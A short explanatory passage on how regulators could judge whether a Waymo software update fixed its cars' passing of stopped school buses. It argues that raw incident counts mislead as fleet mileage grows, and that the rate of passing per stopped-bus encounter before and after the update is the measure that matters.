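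If the fault survived the update, the older incidents are still evidence about the current software, and resetting the mileage count to zero would discard them. But the number of later incidents does not prove that the update failed, because Waymo's fleet has been driving more miles over time. NHTSA would need to know how often the cars encountered stopped school buses before and after the update, and what fraction of those buses they passed.
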